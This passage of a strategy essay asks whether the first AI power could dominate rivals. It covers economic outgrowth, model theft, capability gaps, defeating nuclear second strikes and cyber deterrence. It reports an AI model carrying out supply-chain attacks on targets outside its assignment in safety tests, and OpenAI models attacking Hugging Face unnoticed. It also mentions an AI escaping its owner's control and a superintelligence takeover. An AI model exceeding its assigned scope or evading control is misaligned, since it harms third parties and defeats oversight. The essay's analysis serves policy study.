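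In the discussion of Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified this objection. A project with a budget of $1 billion, he wrote, could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also expected governments to seize a dominant company's assets before the company could overpower them.

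AI projects have since become much larger. One that spends $100 billion a year needs to become only 100 times as productive to reach the level that Christiano called modest. The largest projects are also more visible, which makes it easier for a government to take one over and become the leader itself.

Output may be the wrong measure anyway. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire, and others conquered the Inca, without outproducing either. Another reader objected that the Spanish had many local allies and that disease had killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could have allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between groups of people. Still, the allies and epidemics make it hard to tell how much the Spaniards' technology contributed to the conquests.

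Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He thought such a change was unlikely and that better communication could make it even less likely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of *k* and how much warning others would have. Companies now publish estimates of the share of their research that AI does, so a complete surprise seems less likely than it did in 2014.

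### Could a country win without attacking anyone?

A leader might avoid a fight by growing so rich that nobody could oppose it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, a country with twice its neighbour's output keeps that ratio if both grow by 3% a year. AGI could break this pattern because countries could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as an economy got bigger.

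Davidson represents this with the equation *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *aY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is time and *a* sets the pace. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, has 40%. When the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the rest has grown only two and a half times, and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the process.)

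Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country had AGI, the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might be enough to reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

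No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading with other countries, it would have to learn to build the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson replies that a country whose economy might soon double every year, or even every few weeks, could accept a temporary loss. If every country's output fell by two thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It might not even have to cut trade, since the threat could persuade others to accept terms that let it pull ahead.

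He finds copying the most convincing objection. A follower can grow faster than the leader by adopting technology that others have already developed, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

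Davidson therefore thinks that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be most likely to do this, by extending its controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in one country might also do it.

A lead of a few months is too short for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. If its factories doubled once a year, a country that started with half the world's output would have about 56% after four months, even if nobody else grew at all. It would need to keep its advantage for years, and the others would catch up once it reached the limits of technology.

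Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by taking unowned resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would stay ahead after everyone had the same technology. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, whose paper appears in Forethought's *Our research*, are doubtful. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first country to expand there a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it would make a decisive strategic advantage possible.

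A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion in factories and machines, it would have to overtake everyone else's $400 trillion. That would take about nine doublings, or one a month if it had nine months before a rival caught up. Davidson wouldn't bet on this happening straight after AGI, but he later said it was more plausible with the much better AI that would exist after a software explosion.

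### Copying, spying and theft

Followers can shorten the lag by learning from the leader. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it had more computing power to think with. Davidson argues that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

A follower could catch up faster by stealing the leader's model. Even with spies, the Soviet Union needed four years to test an atomic bomb, because it had to produce the plutonium as well as learn the design. A stolen AI model is already finished, so the thief needs only enough chips to run it. If a follower stole the leader's best model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the lag would shrink to the time it took to put the model to work. Companies protect their models poorly against state attackers, so theft is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that a leader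 could keep its advantage.

An intelligence explosion could also make secrets easier to keep. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AI does all the important research, no human will know the details, so a rival will have nobody to bribe or recruit. The reader also expected the leader's AI to defend its computers far better than the rival's AI could attack them. In that case, a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

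This is plausible late in an explosion but less so at the beginning, when people still run the project and know its methods. A spy who steals the model in the first month leaves the leader with a one-month head start. The reader's argument also depends on the AI being loyal. An AI trying to escape its owner's control might be a worse source of leaks than any employee.

Governments can try to keep the technology within their own countries. The Spectator reported that in 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend non-Americans' access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. Such an order can quickly stop foreign companies from learning by using a model, but it doesn't prevent them from using a stolen copy, and the developer loses customers.

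### How far ahead are the leaders now?

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. Since January, the open models had been about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

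Leads among the top companies are shorter. First place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Even at *k* = 30, a seven-week lag equals only four years of ordinary progress.

The gap between the United States and China appears to be longer, at least in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 comparison of models on cyber tasks. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, open models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. These figures only approximate the national gap, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

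Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private results suggest the gap is nearly twice as long as public benchmarks show, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. However, private testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and if those companies run the models badly, the private results will overstate the gap.

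The measured gap between models also depends on the choice of tests and tools. Interconnects compares Epoch's index with evaluations by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI includes its own benchmark and scores another differently from the public version, which can make the differences between models look larger. Both organisations also test coding with a very simple set of tools, while developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code, so a model might do much better or worse in those products.

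Even a perfect test of released models would miss the ones that companies keep to themselves, and a company in the early stages of an intelligence explosion might have good reason to withhold its best system. Bostrom gives an example from cryptography. British government researchers discovered two of the field's most important ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, and academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978. Anyone who looked only at published work would have thought the academics were ahead.

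Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Two companies might have equally good models, but one with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. If that made its intelligence explosion faster, it would pull ahead of the other company.

Followers today can use the leaders' products, read their papers and train on their outputs. If a leader stopped releasing models and protected its secrets well, a follower now four months behind would have to make the next four months of progress on its own, which would probably take it longer than four months.

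## Could the first to arrive overcome a rival's nuclear weapons?

A country that goes through an intelligence explosion first may have better weapons than anyone else, but a nuclear-armed follower could still destroy its cities. As long as the follower can do that, the leader can't simply invade it or force it to disarm, and so won't rule the world. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that nuclear deterrence is therefore the most important element of the AGI race.

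Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state with "subnuclear dominance" can overpower others in most contests but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" does not. Tan's assumption that second place is worth nothing depends on the leader having something like a strategic monopoly, because he assumes AGI would leave the follower no credible second strike.

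In a 2025 chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the follower could still retaliate. Nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, is fairly safe from invasion even without a powerful ally.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the same question in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that there are three ways to take away a rival's ability to launch a second strike: destroy all its weapons, stop it from ordering their use, or shoot down its missiles.

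### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones to find patterns that human analysts miss.

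The defender could respond by jamming the sensors, playing recorded submarine sounds underwater, or keeping its submarines close to home. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the great powers could move their submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, if the oceans became transparent. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But if an intelligence explosion made sensing technology advance ten times as fast, 20 years of progress could happen in two.

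Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Narrowing down their locations would help an attacker that planned to bombard each area with nuclear warheads. But crews can counter this cheaply by moving at night, driving faster, hiding under netting or mixing with decoys.

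The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons at once.

### Disrupting the order to retaliate

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help most with this through cyberattacks, though he finds them the hardest route to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites and mobile command centres. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

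Fearon argues that governments could isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks. The effects of a successful cyberattack would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

Britain and Russia have both prepared for the loss of their leaders. If a British submarine commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens a letter from the prime minister that may tell him to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically. Cutting communications could therefore set off the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

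Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also identifies cyber conflict as the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. It notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Russia's war against Ukraine. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but that was a much easier target than a government network built to survive a nuclear war.

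### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence wouldn't have to be perfect if a first strike had already destroyed most of the rival's missiles. It would still be very hard, because the system would have to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

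A country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that countries might hide small nuclear devices inside an enemy's territory. This would preserve deterrence, but a government could lose control of a hidden bomb more easily than of a missile in a silo.

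### Weapons nobody has thought of

A superintelligence might also invent a weapon no human has imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so it would be a mistake to think of it as one more weapon.

Fearon compares unlimited speculation about AGI's powers to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. For example, he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash a country's generals. He adds that racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

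He thinks no AI could break the laws of physics or exactly predict complicated events from too little information. It also couldn't predict which plan a general would choose if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. But randomness only prevents prediction, so good enough sensors could still detect a submarine that follows a random route.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

Even if each method worked separately, the attacker would have to use them together to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and silos at almost the same moment, with thousands of pieces of equipment working as intended. Fearon's most persuasive point is that nobody could rehearse this. An AI could simulate the attack, but only by relying on untested assumptions, so it couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success.

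An attacker could test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. A navy that claimed to know where every enemy submarine was could check its predictions against the submarines' later movements. But the attacker couldn't test whether it could destroy all the submarines at once, or whether its malware worked on the enemy's real command network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear war.

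Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to stake the country's survival on the claim being correct and the AI being honest.

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. He argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent, particularly if the defender uses AI to improve its deceptions. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, including Geist, lists hiding versus finding as one of the four. It recommends, among other things, that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of deception and large numbers. The same methods could help a follower protect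 its nuclear forces.

### What if the leader is many generations ahead?

Fearon's argument applies best to one new weapon at a time. A leader many generations ahead, as Shulman and Armstrong imagined, might defeat a countermeasure almost as soon as the follower introduced it.

Nuclear forces are especially exposed to this problem because they have to last for decades. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the example of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, then before the last submarine was first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

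*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than the laws of physics have. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to build more. He expects that AI could do most of the intellectual work behind military hardware, cutting its cost about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors while the follower still paid the old prices.

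His figures don't fully support this conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach the $100,000 he uses to show how AI could reverse the advantage.

Even a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, the direct cost of providing products and services is 31% to 51% of spending. If AI eliminated every other cost, prices would fall to about a third to a half of what they are now. The rest of the saving would have to come from that direct cost, which includes materials and physical labour. Pimpale replies that components could also become much cheaper, since research and testing account for much of their price. Even at equal prices, a leader with a far larger budget could outspend the follower.

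A leader only a few months ahead probably wouldn't have time to build all this, and its rivals would see it trying. But analysing the data it already collects could take much less time. Winter-Levy points out that other countries might not notice a breakthrough of this kind, so they wouldn't know to respond.

A serious problem for Fearon's argument is that a follower can't test its decoys against an AI it has never seen. The leader's AI might recognise every decoy by a detail that no human engineer had noticed. The follower wouldn't know which of its countermeasures still worked, and it might find out only during an attack.

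The leader would be uncertain too, because it couldn't know whether its AI had missed some of the follower's hidden weapons. A mistake would hurt the leader more, since the follower needs only one of its countermeasures to work. This makes a deliberate first strike less attractive, but the situation would still be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. They might also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental war more likely.

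### How many warheads would survive?

Suppose the follower has 1,000 warheads, and the leader has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The last two columns of the table add a missile defence that stops 90% of the surviving warheads.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Average number that get past the defence | Chance that none get past |
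|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Almost zero | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 | 99% |

A 99% success rate would be astonishing for an unrehearsed attack, but on average ten of the follower's 1,000 warheads would still survive. Even with the missile defence, the leader would have only a 37% chance of escaping retaliation, or 14% if the follower had 2,000 warheads.

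Warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together, and Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200. If the follower had ten submarines at sea and the leader had a 99% chance of sinking each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one escaped.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the whole attack relied on one method with a 99% chance of working against every weapon and a 1% chance of failing against all of them. The average number of survivors would still be ten, but the chance that none survived would rise from 0.004% to 99%.

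The calculation therefore supports Fearon if the leader has to overcome many separate obstacles, and his opponents if superintelligence could find one method that works against all of them. Countries keep different kinds of nuclear forces partly to prevent this, since being able to find submarines doesn't help destroy missile silos. Disabling the whole command system would come closer to defeating every force at once, but only until the system recovered.

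Strategists also disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a small chance of one weapon surviving could be enough. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They would see some value in an attack that destroyed 90% of an arsenal, even if 100 of the 1,000 warheads in the example survived.

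According to Tan, a first strike is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* is the attacker's loss from retaliation and *I* is its loss from carrying out the attack. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the chance of success is 50%, about 12 when it is 90%, and about 2 when it is 99%.

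A leader that expected to win permanent control of the world might therefore accept a considerable risk. The formula also assumes that waiting is safe, but a leader that expected to lose its advantage soon would have even more reason to attack.

Leaders may also hold back for moral or political reasons. Winter-Levy says that when only the United States had the bomb, American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Pimpale worries that more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint. Such missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands.

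### Could the leader dominate without disarming anyone?

A leader could try to dominate its rivals while leaving their nuclear weapons alone. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists four powers that people have suggested AGI might give a state: unstoppable attacks, impenetrable defences, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system.

Economic power alone gives a country limited control over a nuclear rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up something it considers vital. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. A government fighting for its survival would usually accept a very high risk.

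Nuclear threats are less useful when less is at stake. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and attacked its airfields, although Russia has nuclear weapons and Ukraine doesn't. When nuclear weapons deter all-out war but not smaller attacks, strategists call it the "stability–instability paradox". *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* argues that such attacks make an unintentional nuclear detonation more likely. A leading side with far better drones and cyberweapons might seize disputed territory or damage a rival's economy, but it would have to guess how far it could go before the rival used nuclear weapons.

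The leader could also gain power gradually. It might refuse to trade with the follower, win over the follower's allies and claim most of the resources in space. The follower probably wouldn't start a nuclear war over any one of these steps, so it could stay safe from invasion and still lose nearly all its influence.

Persuasion and subversion could be even harder to deter. A government might not realise that another country was manipulating its politics, or might be unable to prove who was responsible. If the leading country helped a friendly government into power in a rival country, that government would take control of the rival's nuclear weapons.

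Fearon doubts that AGI could persuade a large majority of people to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects more propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That could still help the leading side, because a divided country would find it harder to respond. But there is little evidence that sowing division would be enough for domination. Winter-Levy says attempts to coerce nuclear powers with sanctions, cyberattacks or information campaigns have had very mixed results at best.

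Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons and, less reliably, to allies they have promised to defend. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor such a promise, so the side that arrives first could dominate them even if Fearon is right about everything else.

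## If two rivals arrived together, would they deter each other?

If two rivals went through an intelligence explosion together, neither would have to face a superintelligence without one of its own. Their nuclear forces would be safer than those of a country that arrived second, because each side could test its decoys against its own AI, which should be about as good as the enemy's. Under informational MAD, each side could also destroy the other's computers, data and communications, even after suffering a full attack itself. A country that relied on AI for most of its work could lose most of its economy this way, so neither side would dare to attack first.

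Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how mutual deterrence would apply to superintelligence. The idea is an analogy that draws on nuclear deterrence and on a debate about cyberwar that began in the 1990s. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defends this kind of borrowing from Cold War strategy, if it is done carefully, because no other body of strategic thought is as rich.

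### From cyber-deterrence to informational MAD

According to OODA Loop, the scholar James Der Derian wrote in 1994 about "cyber-deterrence", the idea that the United States could deter anyone from fighting it by combining its conventional forces with simulations and impressive displays of technology. An enemy might doubt that America would use nuclear weapons, but would believe that it would fight a quick, spectacular war. This is deterrence by one dominant country, nearly the opposite of the mutual deterrence in MAD.

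Crosston (2011), in *World Gone Cyber MAD*, proposed a mutual version, "mutually assured debilitation". He argued that no great power can defend its networks well, so all are about equally vulnerable. If each built up its cyberweapons openly, each would fear a crippling response and none would strike first. The National Interest's *The New MAD World* (2015) also defended cyber MAD, and Government Technology's *Cyber War* used the phrase "Mutually Assured Disruption".

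*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) concluded that MAD between countries with AGI "would not be sufficient to avert catastrophe", even if people kept control of their machines, because AGI would give a hostile government so many ways to do harm. The AGI could work out how best to ruin a rival's economy, or spread malicious code around the world to take over power grids and communications.

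They make this argument in only a paragraph, and don't explain why a rival with its own AGI couldn't make the same threat in return. The argument is more convincing for harm that doesn't look like an attack. A nuclear explosion is an obvious reason to retaliate, but a government whose economy slowly collapsed might never be sure that anyone had caused it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also think AGI would be much easier to copy than earlier disruptive technologies, and that small groups might get hold of it. A threat to wreck data centres wouldn't deter a group that had none of its own.

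### Would the damage be bad enough?

Nuclear retaliation deters because it would be horrifying. Experts on a panel covered by eWeek generally agreed that mutually assured destruction doesn't carry over to cyberwar, partly because cyberattacks destroy so much less than nuclear weapons.

An article in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that threats of retaliation don't prevent attacks when neither society expects to be wiped out, because the urge to hit back is too strong. It compares cyberattacks with bombing before the atomic bomb. In his 1929 book on air defence, E. B. Ashmore predicted that such threats wouldn't stop countries from bombing each other's capitals, and in the Second World War they didn't.

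American officials have disagreed about how bad a cyberattack could be. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned of an "existential" attack after which a government might lose control of the country (Geist 2015, *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age*). Three years later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called the chance of a catastrophic attack remote and said he expected a steady series of smaller ones.

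These judgements were about societies in which people still did most of the work. *Information Warfare and Deterrence* (Harknett, 1996) points out that an attack on networks does serious harm only to a society that depends on them. If AI ran a country's factories, hospitals and army, losing its data centres could be much closer to losing its cities than to losing its email. But two rivals might not depend on AI equally. A country that had kept people in charge of essential services would have less to lose, so its rival's threat would be weaker.

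A rival could retaliate with different weapons from those used against it. Armed Forces Journal's *What about deterrence in an era of cyberwar?* describes a 2013 proposal from the Defense Science Board for a force that could answer a cyberattack with bombers, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. If both rivals still had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, they could threaten to use those. Informational MAD would then be an additional deterrent, and the rivals would rely on it much less.

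### Would the ability to retaliate survive?

A country with nuclear weapons can hide a submarine in the ocean. The nearest equivalent for AI is to store copies of the country's best models and attack software on disconnected machines in many secret places. Models are just files, so this would cost far less than a fleet of submarines. But a stored model can't do anything until someone runs it on many chips, and big data centres are hard to hide. The country would need to conceal enough computing power to organise its retaliation, or prepare the retaliation in advance.

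Preparing cyberweapons in advance is risky because they usually depend on particular flaws in the enemy's systems, and Geist notes that a timely patch can make a well-designed attack useless. An attacker could update its own software just before striking. Malicious code the victim had already hidden in the attacker's networks might survive the update, but the victim might be unable to activate it after losing its communications.

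Harknett calls threats against networks "contestable" because the enemy can repair the damage, route around it or keep fighting without part of the network. The enemy can do very little about the effects of a nuclear explosion, so a nuclear threat is much easier to believe.

Backups could also reduce the damage retaliation does. A missile silo protects missiles but leaves cities exposed, so a country can make its own retaliation more reliable without making the enemy's less damaging. A secret data centre could protect both a country's ability to retaliate and the AI that runs its economy. If both sides built enough of them, neither could hurt the other much. That would weaken informational MAD, but it might not make war more likely, because an attack would also achieve less.

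Crosston accepts that debilitating an enemy would depend largely on surprise, and that his policy would work partly because a country was willing to strike first. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because a weapon that works best in a surprise attack gives both sides a reason to strike first.

But the attacker would have trouble predicting the results. Cold War analysts could estimate the effect of a nuclear strike from the accuracy of the missiles and the strength of the targets. To predict the effect of a cyberattack, the attacker would need to know which systems depended on which others and how each would react. One well-placed attack might bring down dozens of systems, or it might do nothing. Geist thinks a rational attacker would be too unsure of the result to try, but a reckless one might be impossible to deter.

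A superintelligence could make these predictions much better than people can. It would still need accurate information about the enemy's networks, and the enemy's superintelligence could keep changing them and adding decoys.

### Would the victim know who attacked?

In 2007 attackers flooded Estonia's networks with junk traffic for three weeks. Crosston says they hit newspapers, mobile phones, emergency services and the country's largest bank. Estonia suggested that some of the attacks came from Russian government offices but never proved that the government was responsible. Russia blamed nationalists acting on their own.

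Crosston proposes threatening massive retaliation even when a country only suspects who attacked it. This would make it harder for an attacker to escape retaliation by denying responsibility, but it would also let a third country start a war between two others by imitating one of them.

Two countries with superintelligence might find it easier to identify an attacker, because only one other country may have been capable of the attack. The victim would still have to consider whether its own AI was responsible, or whether the rival's AI had acted without orders.

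In tests, AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2% of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, tampering with software or services they relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

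An AI's owner may not know what it has done either. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't learn that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If something similar happened between two countries, the attacking country's leader might sincerely deny it and be wrong. The victim would have to decide whether to retaliate before anyone knew the truth.

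### Can a country show its cyberweapons without losing them?

A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without making the next bomb less effective, but if a country proves it can get into a rival's power grid, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. Geist describes a 2012 suggestion that the United States consider "the digital equivalent of an above-ground nuclear test". Such a test could show that a country was very good at cyberattacks, but not that it could still get into a particular network when it needed to.

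Countries may find it easier to advertise this general skill when AI provides it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" seven months earlier. Foreign governments can learn a good deal about what American AI can do from this rating and the British tests, without learning of any flaw it could exploit.

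That might be enough to make a rival cautious, but states would probably keep their best systems secret. A country threatening another superintelligent power would have to convince it that the attack would get past defences no outsider had seen.

### What if defence wins?

Crosston's proposal depends on his claim that attackers will always have the advantage in cyberspace. Geist gives a reason to doubt this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a small drone and used mathematical methods to prove that its software behaved correctly. A team of hackers studied the complete source code for six weeks and found no way to break in.

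People rarely build software like this because it takes so much expert work. A superintelligence could do that work easily and also repair flaws in older software. AI's progress at cyberattacks in 2026 therefore doesn't show that attackers will win in the end, since defenders can use the same skills to find flaws first.

If both sides had excellent defences, informational MAD would disappear, along with much of the danger it was meant to prevent. Neither side could disarm the other by hacking its computers, though they could still bomb each other's data centres.

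The most dangerous time would be before both countries had secured their software. The first to finish could attack without fearing retaliation in kind, so its rival might strike before losing the ability to retaliate. Even with a superintelligence's help, a large country could need months to replace its old software and insecure hardware, and the two sides would be unlikely to finish on the same day.

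### Who would decide to retaliate?

Mark Young, an analyst whom Crosston quotes, warned that officials facing a major cyberattack would have little time to consult the president. Countries with superintelligence might have even less time, which could tempt them to let AI decide.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this danger with the podcast host Rodriguez. Scharre recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computers reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov treated the warning as false because he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more. Scharre asks whether an AI would have done the same. He thinks competition could push armies to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather keep people involved.

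AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would resist handing nuclear decisions to AI. Voters in democracies would object, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. That resistance is reassuring about nuclear weapons, but leaders may be less careful with cyberweapons, which seem less terrible and may have to work faster.

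How long a government can take to respond to a suspected attack depends mostly on whether its forces would survive one. If it is sure it could still retaliate next week, it can spend several days finding out what happened, but it can't wait that long if it could lose everything in ten minutes. Secure backups would therefore probably do more than faster decisions to prevent an accidental war.

### How fear makes deterrence harder

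Suppose a disarming attack is worth 10 to the attacker if it succeeds and −100 if the victim retaliates. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average. This is more than zero only when *p* is below about 9%, so even a rather unreliable second strike should deter an attack.

That calculation assumes that a country that waits is safe, as Tan does in his formula for a nuclear first strike. If each side instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will strike first, which would also cost it 100, then waiting is worth −50, and attacking is better whenever *p* is below about 55%. To deter an attack, the second strike has to be about six times as reliable as before, even though the gain from attacking has not changed.

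In general, an attack is worthwhile when *p*, the chance of retaliation, is below (*G* + *fC*)/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain from attacking, *C* is the loss from retaliation or from being struck first, and *f* is the chance of being struck first. The table shows how reliable retaliation must be to deter an attack that gains 10. The last column uses a loss of 20, for a cyberattack whose damage a country could recover from.

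| Chance of being struck first | Reliability needed if the cost is 100 | Reliability needed if the cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 25% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% | 93% |

To deter an attack, less destructive retaliation has to be more reliable, which supports the view that mutual disruption is less stable than mutual destruction. Fear of being struck first matters even more. If retaliation is 60% reliable and causes a loss of 100, each side prefers to wait as long as it thinks the chance of being struck first is below 56%. If a false alarm raises both estimates to 60%, both sides will want to attack. Each can also work out that the other wants to attack, which makes its own fear more reasonable.

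Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, did a similar calculation in 1960, comparing the payoffs for striking first and striking second. Geist notes that Ellsberg admitted he had no real-world basis for some of his values. The numbers here have no better basis, and they also depend on the assumption that a successful attack completely removes the danger of being struck. If some danger remained, attacking would be less attractive at every level of fear.

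### How close would the arrivals have to be?

If two rivals arrived a week apart, an intelligence explosion could make that week very important. At thirty times the normal speed, the side one week ahead would lead by about seven months of ordinary progress. OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" in about that time during 2026.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, describes three American companies, with two of them one month behind the leader. At thirty times normal speed, that month would equal two and a half years, and even a one-day lag would equal a month.

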